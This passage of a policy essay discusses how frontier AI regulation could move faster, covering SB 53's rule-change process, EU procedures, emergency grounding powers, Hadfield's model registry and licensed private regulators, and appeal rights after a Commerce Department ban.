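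Money also affects where experts work. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, one of its contributors has joined the California office that receives AI incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI.

Even skilled evaluators need time to assess an AI company. Lorica reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. A regulator that starts a new inquiry for each model will often finish after the company has moved on to the next one, so it would do better to keep staff inside the company permanently.

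### Faster ways to change the rules

Legislatures can leave the details to others. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Under that approach, companies write their own safety plans and can revise them quickly. The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice finished in under a year. But Europe's standards bodies missed a 2025 deadline for technical standards on high-risk AI systems, which the Commission had requested in 2023. The delay was one of the main reasons the EU postponed its rules for those systems.

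The text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the department cannot make them itself. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, almost 13 months after Kaplan's post. A bill passed with a two-thirds majority could take effect at once. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. California could give its department a similar power, perhaps within limits set by the legislature.

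Emergency powers are faster still. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash, using authority it already had. It could do so partly because it knew which airlines flew the aircraft. No American agency has a comparable list for AI models.

### Registration and licensed private regulators

Hadfield proposes requiring developers to register each frontier model with a country's government before offering it there. They would disclose the model's size, training data, computing power, test results and known risks, but wouldn't have to meet a safety standard. The disclosures would be confidential, so companies could give officials information that they would not show competitors.

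Commercial buyers would face penalties if they used a model without checking its registration, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Foreign developers would therefore have to register to sell to businesses in the country. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the affected registrations, and buyers would have to stop using those models. Buyers' software might check the registration each time it called a model.

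Suspending a model's registration would be much quicker than passing a new law for each danger, but it would mainly control sales. A developer could still use an unregistered model for its own research, and a criminal with a downloaded copy would ignore the suspension. Hadfield proposed an initial threshold just above the largest model of 2023, which would have the same problem as California's if nobody updated it. A badly set threshold would do less harm, however, because registration requires only disclosure.

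Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would work out the tests and safeguards needed to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one and follow its requirements. The government would check the regulators' results and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed.

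The closest American example is FINRA, a private body that makes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. FINRA has no competitors. Hadfield wants several private regulators to compete so that investors will pay for better ways to test AI.

Competition could also make private regulators lenient, since developers would choose who regulates them. Hadfield replies that a regulator that fails to achieve the government's outcome would lose its licence and all its customers. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The government did not take away any leading agency's registration. With only about five frontier developers, officials might likewise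 hesitate to close a private regulator that two of those developers relied on. Officials would also find it hard to judge whether a regulator is preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for frequent, measurable failures, such as biased hiring software, than for the gravest risks.

No state has yet built its frontier AI law around this idea. According to AEI, the laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, but it did not become law that year. In June 2026, Amodei included licensed private evaluators among the options for federal testing.

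### What speed costs

Slow procedures often protect people. A federal agency making a rule ordinarily publishes a draft, considers objections and gives reasons that a court can review. The Commerce Department skipped these steps in June, so Anthropic had few ways to challenge the decision and outsiders had to guess at the reasons.

Anthropic's draft bill would concentrate this kind of discretion in the Commerce Department, which would in effect be the only agency that could stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A single agency can decide quickly, but developers would have nowhere else to go if its officials were careless or biased. Hadfield's registry has a similar weakness, because a suspension would rest on evidence that the public could not see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress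 subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. Lawmakers could use the same power to check on a secretive regulator.

Congress could let an agency act first and hear objections soon afterwards, as it already does in aviation. If the FAA suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency is real. The board must rule on that within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. Anthropic's customers were without Fable for 19 days, so under similar rules the company would have had a ruling on the emergency before the ban ended, but probably not a decision on the full appeal.
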